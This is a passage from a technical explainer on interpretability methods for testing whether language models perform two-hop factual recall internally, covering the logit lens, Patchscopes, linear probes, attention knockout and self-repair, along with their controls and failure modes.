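| Types of prompt above 80%, second hop (of 52) | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The first-hop result is stronger, at roughly 70% overall, and improves with model size, while the second-hop result is only moderately above chance and doesn't improve. The comparison with another relation is the better test of the first hop because it keeps the song in both prompts. Mentioning "Superstition" could raise "Stevie" by direct association, whether or not the prompt asks for the singer, and keeping the song removes most of that advantage. The rate for the two smaller models drops by 8 percentage points in this comparison.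 The control is imperfect because phrases such as "a plagiarist of" are also rarer and less natural.

The layer of the peak raises a more serious problem. For the 7-billion model, the 71% comes from layer 31, its last layer (Yang and colleagues count from zero). At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next word, and "Stevie Wonder" could easily follow "the singer of 'Superstition'". There is no later layer to carry this information from the song title to the last position, so it cannot contribute to the answer. The second-hop peak is at layer 30, where a change can reach the last position only through the attention of the final layer. That leaves almost no computation for looking up someone's mother. These peaks therefore don't locate the two hops. The relation test, which peaks at layer 20, gives a more plausible location for a first hop that the model could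 use.

Yang and colleagues also counted the prompts that passed both tests at the same layer, which would be 25% by chance. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 46% with the changed source entity and 38% with the changed relation, which they read as moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. But multiplying the peak rates for the separate tests gives 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% and 0.63 × 0.64 = 40%, about what one would expect if the two tests were independent. If the second hop depended on the first, one might expect more prompts to pass both.

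The average hides large differences between types. In the 70-billion model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts with the changed source entity, a threshold chosen because it is 80% squared. Some results rest on few prompts. For example, "President of anthem's country" passed the source-entity test in at least 92% of cases for every model, but it has only 38 prompts.

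Unlike Biran and colleagues' dataset, TwoHopFact doesn't exclude shortcuts. One prompt asks for the birth country of the president of Somalia, and the answer is Somalia, which a model could copy from the prompt. The measurements also include questions that the model gets wrong. However, Yang and colleagues argue that their figures may be a lower bound, because they examine one layer at a time and the model could spread the computation over several layers and tokens.

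A control experiment tested whether the entity recall score measures recall. When a comma follows a description, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',", the singer's name is a natural continuation. If the score measures recall, raising it at the end of the description should make the model more likely to write the name after the comma. In LLaMA 2 7B, the only model tested this way, it did so more often than chance at most middle and late layers. The control excluded descriptions that end in a quotation mark, including the "Superstition" example, because adding a comma there changes how the model splits the text. The result shows that changing the hidden state in the direction that raises the score can affect which name the model writes two tokens later, but not that the model uses that direction to find the singer's mother.

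### Names with more than one token

A logit lens gives probabilities for single tokens, but most names span several. The usual solution is to score only the first token. This works well for a distinctive first name such as "Stevie", but less well for "John Lennon", because thousands of other people's names also start with "John".

The entity recall score uses only the first token of a bridge entity's name, so it can't distinguish the University of Mumbai from the University of Birmingham, both of which are bridge entities in TwoHopFact. If a researcher replaces the founder of one with the founder of the other, the correct bridge entity changes but the scored token does not. For *The Jungle Book*, another bridge entity, the score measures the probability of "The". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the first token is an approximation.

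The result also depends on which language and spelling are scored. The survey reports that projections from the middle layers of multilingual models tend towards English words even when the prompt is in another language. For a Korean question about Australia, a researcher who scored only the Korean name might miss the English one even if it appeared clearly. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and scoring the wrong one can make an entity seem absent.

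A researcher can fix some of this by keeping only bridge entities whose first token is distinctive within the set, or by adding up the probabilities of all the usual spellings. In small models trained from scratch on symbolic facts, each entity can have its own token. Patchscopes avoids the problem by having the model write out the whole name from the hidden state.

### Readable words that the model does not use

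A clear projection can still be irrelevant to the answer. The last-layer peak in Yang and colleagues' results is certainly an example, because the model cannot move information from that layer to another position. Their second-hop test gives weaker evidence that projections at other layers can also be irrelevant. Even at the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the recall of the bridge entity failed to improve consistency in 36% of prompts. In those cases the bridge entity's name may have been readable without helping the second hop, though the test only tracks very small changes in one direction. Zhang and colleagues accordingly class vocabulary projection as correlational and warn that a component with a high score may not be necessary for the output.

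### Vectors that steer a model but cannot be read

Conversely, a vector can change a model's behaviour even when the lens finds no trace of the answer. Nadaf (2026) studied this in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a single-author preprint from April. The experiments used function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a country's capital. Nadaf made each one by averaging the hidden states from 15 prompts that contained worked examples of the task and subtracting the average from 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt can make the model perform the task.

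Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which gives 72 combinations. A vector counted as working if adding it gave more than 10% accuracy. The answer counted as readable if, on prompts without the added vector, it was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Both conditions held in 58 combinations. In 10, the vector worked but the answer was not readable, and the reverse was true in only 3. The most striking case was the capital-city task on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy but the answer was readable in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. The vectors themselves projected to meaningless word fragments, even when they produced over 90% accuracy.

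To check whether rotated or stretched representations were the cause, Nadaf repeated the test with a form of tuned lens, which made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 combinations. (The preprint gives 10 such combinations in one place and 14 in another. In at least one model, the extra combination is a sentiment-reversal task, which the two analyses seem to score differently.) But this tuned lens could only rescale each coordinate separately and add an offset, so it couldn't undo the rotation in the toy example, where the information about Lennon has moved from the first coordinate to the second. The test therefore makes stretching and shifting unlikely explanations but doesn't rule out rotation.

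A small neural network, trained to recover the answers from the hidden states, succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations. When the instruction-tuned Gemma model had to name a word's first letter, both lenses found the answer in 8% of cases and the network in 91%. The same network trained on shuffled answers reached 35%, so the information was present in a form that both lenses missed. Nadaf concludes that the encoding is nonlinear, but did not test a full tuned lens, so a simple rotation could also explain the result. The shuffled control also showed that a network can score well without using the hidden state. On the task of naming an object's colour, the network scored 82% to 88% on all six models, but the shuffled version did at least as well, because there are few colours and a network can learn which ones are common.

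The capital-city case is less convincing than it looks. Without the added vector, the best reading was 5.6%, at layer 32. This is the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output, so the model itself rarely had the expected token among its ten most likely next tokens, and the lens can't be faulted for failing to find it. Even with the vector added, the highest reading was 7.8%. If this includes the last layer, it is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy unless the two measures count different things. They may well, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens reading counted only the very next one. The results also vary by model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector raised the reading for the colour task from 1% to 92%.

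For two-hop questions, the finding matters more for the relations than for the entities. Nadaf interprets a function vector as an instruction to perform an operation, and "find the spouse" is such an instruction. A model could hold it at the last position even if the projection produced nothing resembling the word "spouse". The logit lens is more likely to detect an entity such as Lennon, because the output matrix has entries for the tokens in his name, but it could miss him too if the hidden state were rotated.

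## Decoding hidden states with a second prompt or a trained probe

A vocabulary projection scores one token at a time, and it works only if a layer represents entities in roughly the same directions as the output matrix. Two common alternatives are to insert the hidden state into a different prompt and let the model describe it, or to train a small classifier to recognise entities from hidden states. Either method may find a bridge entity that the projection misses, but both can also produce its name at a layer where the model hasn't yet retrieved it.

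### The Patchscopes procedure

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a general way of decoding a hidden state with a second prompt. To look for Lennon, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the hidden state at the first-hop position after some layer, the source layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". The pattern encourages the model to describe whatever comes last.
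3. Run the model on the second prompt up to a chosen insertion layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the recorded one, and run the remaining layers.
4. Let the model continue the text for about 20 tokens and search the result for "John Lennon".

The researcher then repeats this for every source layer. The second prompt doesn't mention the song, so only the inserted state connects the two runs.

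Because the model writes its description one token after another, it can give a full name instead of only the first token.

The method can also read earlier layers than the logit lens. In the notation of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the insertion is

h*(l*) ← f(h(l))

where h(l) is the recorded state, h*(l*) is the state at "x" after insertion layer l*, and f is an optional transformation. The logit lens is the special case in which f changes nothing and l* is the last layer. No layers remain to process the state, so it must already be in the format that the output matrix expects. If the researcher instead inserts a state from layer 5 at layer 5, it enters layer 6, which normally receives states of this kind, and the rest of the model converts it into words.

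Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this approach to follow how Vicuna 13B reads the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They inserted the last token's state at the same layer it came from. For layers 1 to 3, the model described a country. For layers 4 and 5 it described a royal title, and for layer 6 it described Diana herself. Across 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. The original "x" may contaminate the descriptions, because the insertion replaces its state only from the insertion layer upwards and later tokens can still attend to it in the layers below. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses the entity. Descriptions of obscure entities were much worse throughout, so failing to find an obscure bridge entity is weak evidence that it is absent.

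The advantage in early layers also depends on what one wants to decode. At recovering the model's next-token prediction, a Patchscopes prompt outperformed both the logit lens and a tuned lens from layer 10 upwards in four models. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

### Retrieval during the second run

The layers above the insertion point can also look up new facts. Suppose the state from layer 5 represents only the song. The model may then write "song by John Lennon", and the search will find the bridge entity even though the original run had not retrieved the performer by layer 5. If the state represents the phrase "the performer of Imagine", the second run may carry out the first hop itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information, so a hit doesn't guarantee that the inserted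 state stored everything in the output.

This is a serious problem for locating the first hop. If the model answers through Lennon, the state at layer 5 must contain enough for later layers to find him in the original run too. Decoding Lennon in the second run may therefore show only that the model could retrieve him from that state. Inserting the state at a late layer leaves less computation for a lookup, but a state from layer 5 may not be in a format that layer 28 can use.

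### False hits from repeated tries

A researcher who doesn't know which insertion layer works best may try them all and count a success if any of the resulting texts contains the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored Patchscopes this way when they compared it with a trained classifier on GPT-J. Patchscopes scored 47.8% at naming a company's chief executive, and the classifier scored 5.0%. But Patchscopes had 28 attempts for each state, one for each of GPT-J's layers, while the classifier had one. They also used insertion to correct failed two-hop answers, and counted a success at any pair of source and insertion layers, which allows 1,600 attempts in a model with 40 layers.

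Suppose a model has 32 insertion layers and the researcher samples three texts at each. That makes 96 tries per source layer. If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of producing the bridge entity's name by accident, the chance of at least one false hit at a given source layer is

1 − 0.999^96 ≈ 9%

Over 32 source layers there are 3,072 tries, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^3072 ≈ 95%. The result depends heavily on how easy the name is to guess:

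| False hit rate per try | At least one false hit at a source layer | At least one over 32 source layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 95% |
| 1% | 62% | nearly 100% |

A country may come up by chance in 1% of tries, while a little-known person might never come up that way. Neighbouring insertion layers often lead to similar texts, so real tries are not independent and the true figures would be lower than these.

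False hits are a particular problem for a measure that records the earliest layer at which the entity appears. A false hit after the true layer has no effect, but one before it replaces the true value, so every error makes the recorded layer too early. If Lennon truly becomes decodable at layer 15 and the false hit rate is 0.1%, a false hit comes first in about 74% of questions, and the average recorded layer is about 8. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the first hop happens early. Fixing one insertion layer in advance and sampling one text would reduce the chance of any false hit across all 32 source layers to about 3%.

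### When stored associations override the state

The model may also describe what it usually associates with a word instead of what the inserted state represents. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with phrases such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They recorded the state at "broccoli" and inserted it at "x" in a question that asked whether the colour of x is green or purple. The faithful answer would be purple. They also ran the question with the order of the colours swapped to cancel any preference for the first or last option.

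Across four models, Patchscopes did 18.84% worse on average for nouns that a model strongly associates with one colour than for nouns for which it has no clear preference. The drop ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%. For the nouns with a strong association, Llama 3 8B gave the colour in the source prompt only 23.4% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3 4B, did so 48.2% of the time. Choosing at random between the two colours would score about 50%.

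Their remedy subtracts the model's ordinary preference. They run the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of "x" and no inserted state, then combine the two sets of logits:

corrected = (1 + α) · patched − α · unpatched

Suppose the patched run gives green a logit of 3 and purple a logit of 2, while the unpatched run gives them 4 and 1. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for green and 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for purple, so the answer changes from green to purple. In the colour test, the correction raised Llama 3 8B's score from 23.4% to 56.4% and Qwen3 4B's from 48.2% to 73.5%.

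This is harder to apply to a two-hop question. With broccoli, the source prompt and the usual association point to different colours, so subtracting the usual association reveals the colour from the prompt. With "the performer of Imagine", both point to Lennon. Subtracting what the model writes about "Imagine" would remove a false hit that comes from describing the song, but it could also remove a true one.

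### Naming the entity without any inserted state

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the tests used to validate such methods require a hidden state. The tests covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. Given the original text and the question but no hidden state, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly and Ministral 8B 68%. Patchscopes scored 38% and 27% with the same two models. The tests therefore can't show that a decoder finds anything in the state beyond the words of the input. Two-hop questions have the same weakness, because a decoding model that recovers only the words "the performer of Imagine" from the state can work out Lennon by itself.

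To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and assigned them shuffled attributes, so that a name gave no clue to a person's country or favourite food. They fine-tuned one model on these people's biographies and decoded its hidden states with a model that had not seen them. Patchscopes named the favourite sport in 24% of cases and the favourite board game in 27%, while a single text prompt scored 3% and 0%. This looked like information from the hidden states. But Patchscopes had one try per insertion layer, so Li and colleagues also gave an ordinary model the same number of text prompts, with no inserted states:

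| Attribute | Patchscopes | Repeated prompts without a state |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 9% | 3% |
| Favourite food | 0% | 0% |
| Favourite drink | 1% | 0% |
| Favourite music genre | 10% | 7% |
| Favourite sport | 24% | 19% |
| Favourite board game | 27% | 19% |

Most of the apparent success therefore seems to come from repeated guesses among a few common sports and games. Patchscopes still does slightly better on five attributes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model's wordier answers, which often exceeded the 20-token limit, though the hidden states may also have contributed a little.

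In another test, only the decoding model had learned facts about the invented people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%. The decoding model may have recovered a name from the state and retrieved the person's attributes itself, or it may have guessed, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Two-hop studies usually use the same model for both runs, which avoids a mismatch in knowledge. But the second run can then retrieve any fact that the first could, so a correct name doesn't show which run retrieved it.

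### Controls for a Patchscopes result

The simplest control is an unpatched baseline. The researcher runs the second prompt with an ordinary "x", using the same number of insertion layers and samples, and counts how often the bridge entity's name appears. This measures how easily the model produces the name by chance, but an ordinary "x" gives no hint that the answer should be a musician.

Shuffled states, taken from prompts about other songs, provide a stricter comparison. For example, the researcher inserts the state from "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is" and again searches for John Lennon. If his name appears in 12% of texts with the correct state and 9% with shuffled states, only the 3-percentage-point difference is evidence about Lennon. This control doesn't rule out hits that occur because the text describes "Imagine". To check for those, the researcher can insert the state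 from a prompt about the same song that doesn't ask for the performer, such as "The release year of Imagine is". If Lennon appears just as often, the hits don't show that the model responded to the word "performer".

Filtering the output removes some further errors. After describing "x", the model may continue the list with other entities, possibly including Lennon. When the prompt contained worked examples, Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore cut off the text where a new entry began. Li and colleagues found a case where the correct answer appeared only as part of a longer word, so a search should match whole names. It also makes sense to discard texts that describe the song, though this can remove genuine hits.

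### Trained linear probes

For K candidate bridge entities, a linear probe, the simplest kind of trained classifier, computes

p = softmax(A · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row for each candidate and b is a list of K offsets. The researcher collects hidden states from questions with known bridge entities, adjusts A and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct ones, and tests it on questions that it has not seen. Each layer gets its own probe. Unlike a tuned lens, a probe learns from the researcher's labels, so it has no reason to discard Lennon at "Imagine".

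A probe can predict only entities that appear in its training labels. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to recover a country's capital from the country's hidden state, and Patchscopes scored 61.6% while the probe scored 0%. Each capital belongs to only one country, so the capitals in the test set were presumably missing from the training set. A probe for bridge entities therefore needs several questions that share each entity, such as questions about different songs by Lennon.

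A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use, as Xun's tests on Pythia suggested. For example, one coordinate of the hidden state might be high whenever the performer is Lennon, while every later layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that such information can be left over from earlier processing.

### Control tasks

The probe may also have learned the fact from its training examples. If many of them are prompts about "Imagine" labelled "John Lennon", it only has to recognise the title. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorisation. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed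 part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
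| Neural network with one hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but could memorise almost any labels, so its high accuracy shows less about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison between layers matters even more for a layer profile. Part-of-speech probes are slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read there.

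For two-hop questions, a researcher could assign each song a random performer, keep the assignment fixed across prompts and train a probe on these labels. If that probe does nearly as well as one trained on the true performers, the latter may have just memorised which title goes with which label. The researcher could also train a probe on some of Lennon's songs and test it on others, so that memorising titles doesn't help.

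Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control task with random labels, is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same work had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. The hidden states also contribute, because a probe can memorise labels for words only if the states identify those words.

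Random labels may also miss other ways for a probe to score well. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting a state from a written chain of reasoning would help a model answer. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

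A two-hop study that mixes singers and countries needs a similar control. A probe could distinguish Lennon from Australia by detecting whether the question asks for a performer or a nationality. Shuffling the labels only among questions with the same first relation would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from detecting the relation.

### Comparing the decoders

A tuned lens needs no labels, but the amount of training grows quickly with model size. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, one layer's matrix has about 17 million entries. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about half a million trainable numbers by restricting the form of the matrix. In GPT-2 Small, both the full and the reduced lens matched the model's output worst in the earliest layers. The paper also relays an observation that tuned lenses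 can show the final prediction while skipping intermediate results. On the Imagine prompt, such a lens might show Ono at the last position without ever showing Lennon.

That observation comes from the developers of the Jacobian lens, a newer decoder. The lens estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's later outputs on average, then uses that estimate to project the state onto the vocabulary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the lens has been useful for tasks with several reasoning steps. It still scores only single tokens, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers.

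Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Patchscopes did better than the probe in early layers, and that almost all the cases where it did worse came from later layers. They suggest that late states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder for the model to retrieve.

| Decoder | Training needed | Layers it can read | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
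|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Mostly later layers | A token that scores highly in every prompt, or that begins many names | The layer represents the entity in different directions from the output matrix |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and an offset for each layer, fitted to the model's own output | Earlier than the logit lens, but weakest in the first layers | The lens associates the title with the performer before the model does | The lens drops the bridge entity because it doesn't help to predict the output |
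| Patchscopes | None within one model | Early and middle layers, less reliably the last ones | The model guesses the name in one of many tries, or retrieves it during the second run | The state doesn't fit the second prompt, or a stored association overrides it |
| Linear probe | Labelled questions for each candidate entity and a probe for each layer | Any layer | The probe memorises titles, or reads information that the model ignores | The entity is missing from the labels, or the encoding is not linear |

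Of the four methods, only the logit lens cannot carry out the first hop itself, because it has no trained parameters and runs no further layers. If Patchscopes decodes Lennon at layer 5 but the logit lens decodes him only from layer 15, the model had probably retrieved him by layer 15, provided that the lens doesn't rank his name highly in every prompt. The Patchscopes result alone doesn't show that the model had retrieved him by layer 5, because Patchscopes could have carried out the first hop itself.

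## Cutting attention between positions

Lennon may be decodable from the hidden state at "Imagine", but the model predicts its answer at "is". To test whether the answer depends on information passed from the title to "is", a researcher can block attention between the two positions in some layers and run the rest of the model as usual. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They took the idea from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does.

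### The procedure

Each attention head computes its weights as

weights = softmax(q · k / √d + M)

where q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and M is the mask, which normally holds −∞ for later tokens and 0 for all others. Knockout adds one more forbidden pair, in every head:

M(l+1)[r, c] = −∞

Here r is the position that attends ("is") and c is the position it is blocked from attending to ("Imagine"). Softmax turns the score of −∞ into a weight of zero, so nothing passes directly from c to r in that layer. The layer is l+1 because its attention uses the states that layer l produced, so two studies can give the same cut layer numbers that differ by one.

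To build a layer profile, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and record P, the probability of the answer's first token.
2. Choose a window of neighbouring layers and add the cut to each of them.
3. Run the prompt again and record the new probability, P′.
4. Compute the relative change, (P′ − P) / P.
5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

If the probability of "Yoko" falls from 0.60 to 0.24, the relative change is −60%. This measure can't go below −100%, but it has no fixed upper limit. A question on which the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as +400%, which in an average cancels out four questions on which the probability falls to 0. Restricting the test to questions that the model answers correctly avoids most such cases.

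The alternative is to record whether the model's answer changes, which can give a different result. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 is large but may leave "Yoko" as the top answer, while a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 may be enough to put another name on top.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) describes cutting attention by setting attention scores to zero. This works if "scores" means the weights after softmax, but before softmax a score of zero can still produce a substantial weight.

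### The side effect on the other positions

Attention weights always sum to one, so removing one position gives its share to the others. Suppose that "is" can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Position | Score | Weight before the cut | Weight after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| performer | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| spouse | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The cut removes the information from "Imagine", but it also triples the contributions of "performer" and "spouse". If the answer gets worse, the cause may be the missing title, or the extra signal from the other two words may have overwhelmed something else.

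Blocking a position with weight w multiplies every remaining weight by 1 / (1 − w). The factor is 1.1 for a weight of 0.1, 2 for a weight of 0.5 and 10 for a weight of 0.9. This side effect is therefore largest when blocking the positions that receive the most attention, which are also the ones researchers most want to test.

Replacing the value vector from "Imagine" with zeros and leaving the attention weights alone avoids the rescaling. Geva and colleagues regard this as having the same blocking effect. It does block the same information, and the weights on "performer" and "spouse" stay at 0.24 and 0.09, but the head's output vector is usually shorter than normal, which is a different disturbance.

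In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token of a prompt substantially lowered the answer's probability, whatever that token was. The rescaling may be part of the reason, if the first token normally receives a large weight. When they left the first position unblocked, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and the effect of blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to under 5%. This is a particular problem for prompts that begin with the source entity, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", because blocking "Mozart" may also block the first position.

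### Choosing the layers, heads and control positions

A narrow window gives better resolution but may miss information that the model moves gradually. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same overall pattern, with larger falls for wider windows. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the relation words in just one layer had no significant effect, which suggests that several layers move this information.

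A wide window blurs the profile. Suppose that "is" reads the title only in layer 20. A nine-layer window contains layer 20 whenever its centre is anywhere from layer 16 to layer 24, so the profile shows a trough nine layers wide, a width that reflects the window rather than the model. Fierro and colleagues scale the window to about 18% of the model's layers, which makes profiles from models of different depths easier to compare.

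A sliding window also leaves attention intact in the layers above it. If "is" normally reads the title in layer 15 but would read it in layer 25 if it were still missing, a window over layers 13 to 17 shows no effect, and neither does one over layers 23 to 27. Cutting attention from a chosen layer all the way to the top reveals this backup read. A cut from layer 15 onwards blocks both reads and ruins the answer, while a cut from layer 16 onwards has no effect because the title has already reached "is". This kind of cut can show where reading ends, but it disturbs far more of the model than a short window does.

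Most studies block all the heads in a layer, which tests whether important information moves between the two positions in that layer. Blocking a single head can show which one carries the information, but other heads may carry it too. Geva and colleagues looked for GPT-2 heads whose weights directly link a subject to the right answer. They found such a head for 30.2% of the cases in which attention produced the answer. The links involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, so removing any one head might change little.

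Blocking attention to control positions shows whether a fall is specific to the position of interest. For the Imagine prompt, a researcher could also block "is" from attending to "performer", "spouse" and itself. The ideal control receives about as much attention as "Imagine", so blocking either one causes about the same rescaling.

Testing each token of a name separately is also useful. Geva and colleagues blocked all but one of a subject's tokens. The prediction usually remained when the last token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when that token was blocked. This supports using the last token of the phrase as the first-hop position.

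### Recall of single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues used prompts about one fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answered correctly. The windows covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the non-subject positions, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the peak in earlier layers. So the model first moves information from "is owned by" to the last position, and then information from "Beats Music". A gradient-based estimate of how much each position contributes to the output gave the same order.

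Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers whether the subject came first in the prompt or later. When the relation came first, blocking attention to it had a larger effect, spread over nearly all layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first-position effect rather than to a different way of recalling the fact.

They then asked what the subject's hidden state contains by the time the last position reads it. They projected the state onto the vocabulary, took the 50 most probable tokens, and calculated the percentage associated with the subject, which they call the attributes rate. To build the set of associated tokens, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,100 tokens per subject. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a rate of about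 2%.

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the starting vectors, even the best single token of each subject averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers, so some of the rise could come from the projection becoming more reliable. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection works best.

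Setting sublayer outputs to zero at the subject's last token helps show which sublayers add these associations. In GPT-2, doing this to ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%.

For the last step, they projected each attention update at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for most prompts, but for far fewer when they blocked part of the input:

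| Positions blocked from the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything else, including the last position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All but the subject's last token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

MLP updates had the answer as their top token for only 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 and 41% in GPT-J. Attention also did more than copy an already prominent word. When it produced the answer in GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's state. In another test, making attention read the subject's state from an early layer, before the MLPs had finished enriching it, reduced the share of prompts for which attention produced the answer by up to half.

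These results support a three-stage account of recall. In "Beats Music is owned by", early MLPs add associations such as Apple to the representation at "Music", information from "is owned by" moves to the last position, and attention heads in upper layers then use the relation to pick out "Apple". This account fits roughly 70% of the predictions, and the rest may work differently.

This account covers only a single lookup. Biran and colleagues apply the same kind of cut to two-hop questions.

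### When a cut has no effect

A profile can be flat even when the information was necessary, because the information may have taken an indirect route through another token. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", no token comes between the title and "is", so the last title token has no such route. If the prompt instead ends with a question mark and "Answer:", the tokens between the title and the final colon can attend to the title and carry information from it to the colon. Blocking only the colon from attending to "Imagine" may then change nothing, even though the title is essential.

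The structure of a two-hop prompt can create this problem. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model may identify Mozart's mother at the "mother" position and read her identity from there. Blocking attention from "is" to "Mozart" would then have little effect, even though the model needed his name for the first hop. To test the first hop, the researcher should instead block attention to "Mozart" from "mother", or from every later position.

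The information may also have moved before the window begins. If attention copied information from the title to "is" in layer 8, the residual stream can keep it, and a cut in layers 15 to 19 comes too late. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leakage and use windows of several layers to reduce it, but a nine-layer window in a 48-layer model leaves attention intact in the other 39. Cuts that start in different layers and run to the top can help show by which layer the necessary information has arrived.

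### Self-repair

The third possibility is that later parts of the model make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by replacing the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting any influence on later layers. They define

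self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mainly in later layers, and on ordinary text as well as special tasks. In Pythia-1B, they tested every head on a million tokens. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing an important head still left a small but noticeable loss. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

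Some of the repair comes from the final layer norm, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its length, and requires no other component to react. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15.5, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing that head makes the state 2% shorter. The layer norm then enlarges the remaining 15.0 to 15.0 / 0.98 ≈ 15.3, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shrank the divisor on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and replacing it with zeros shrank the divisor on all of them. Across many layers, this mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is a rough indication.

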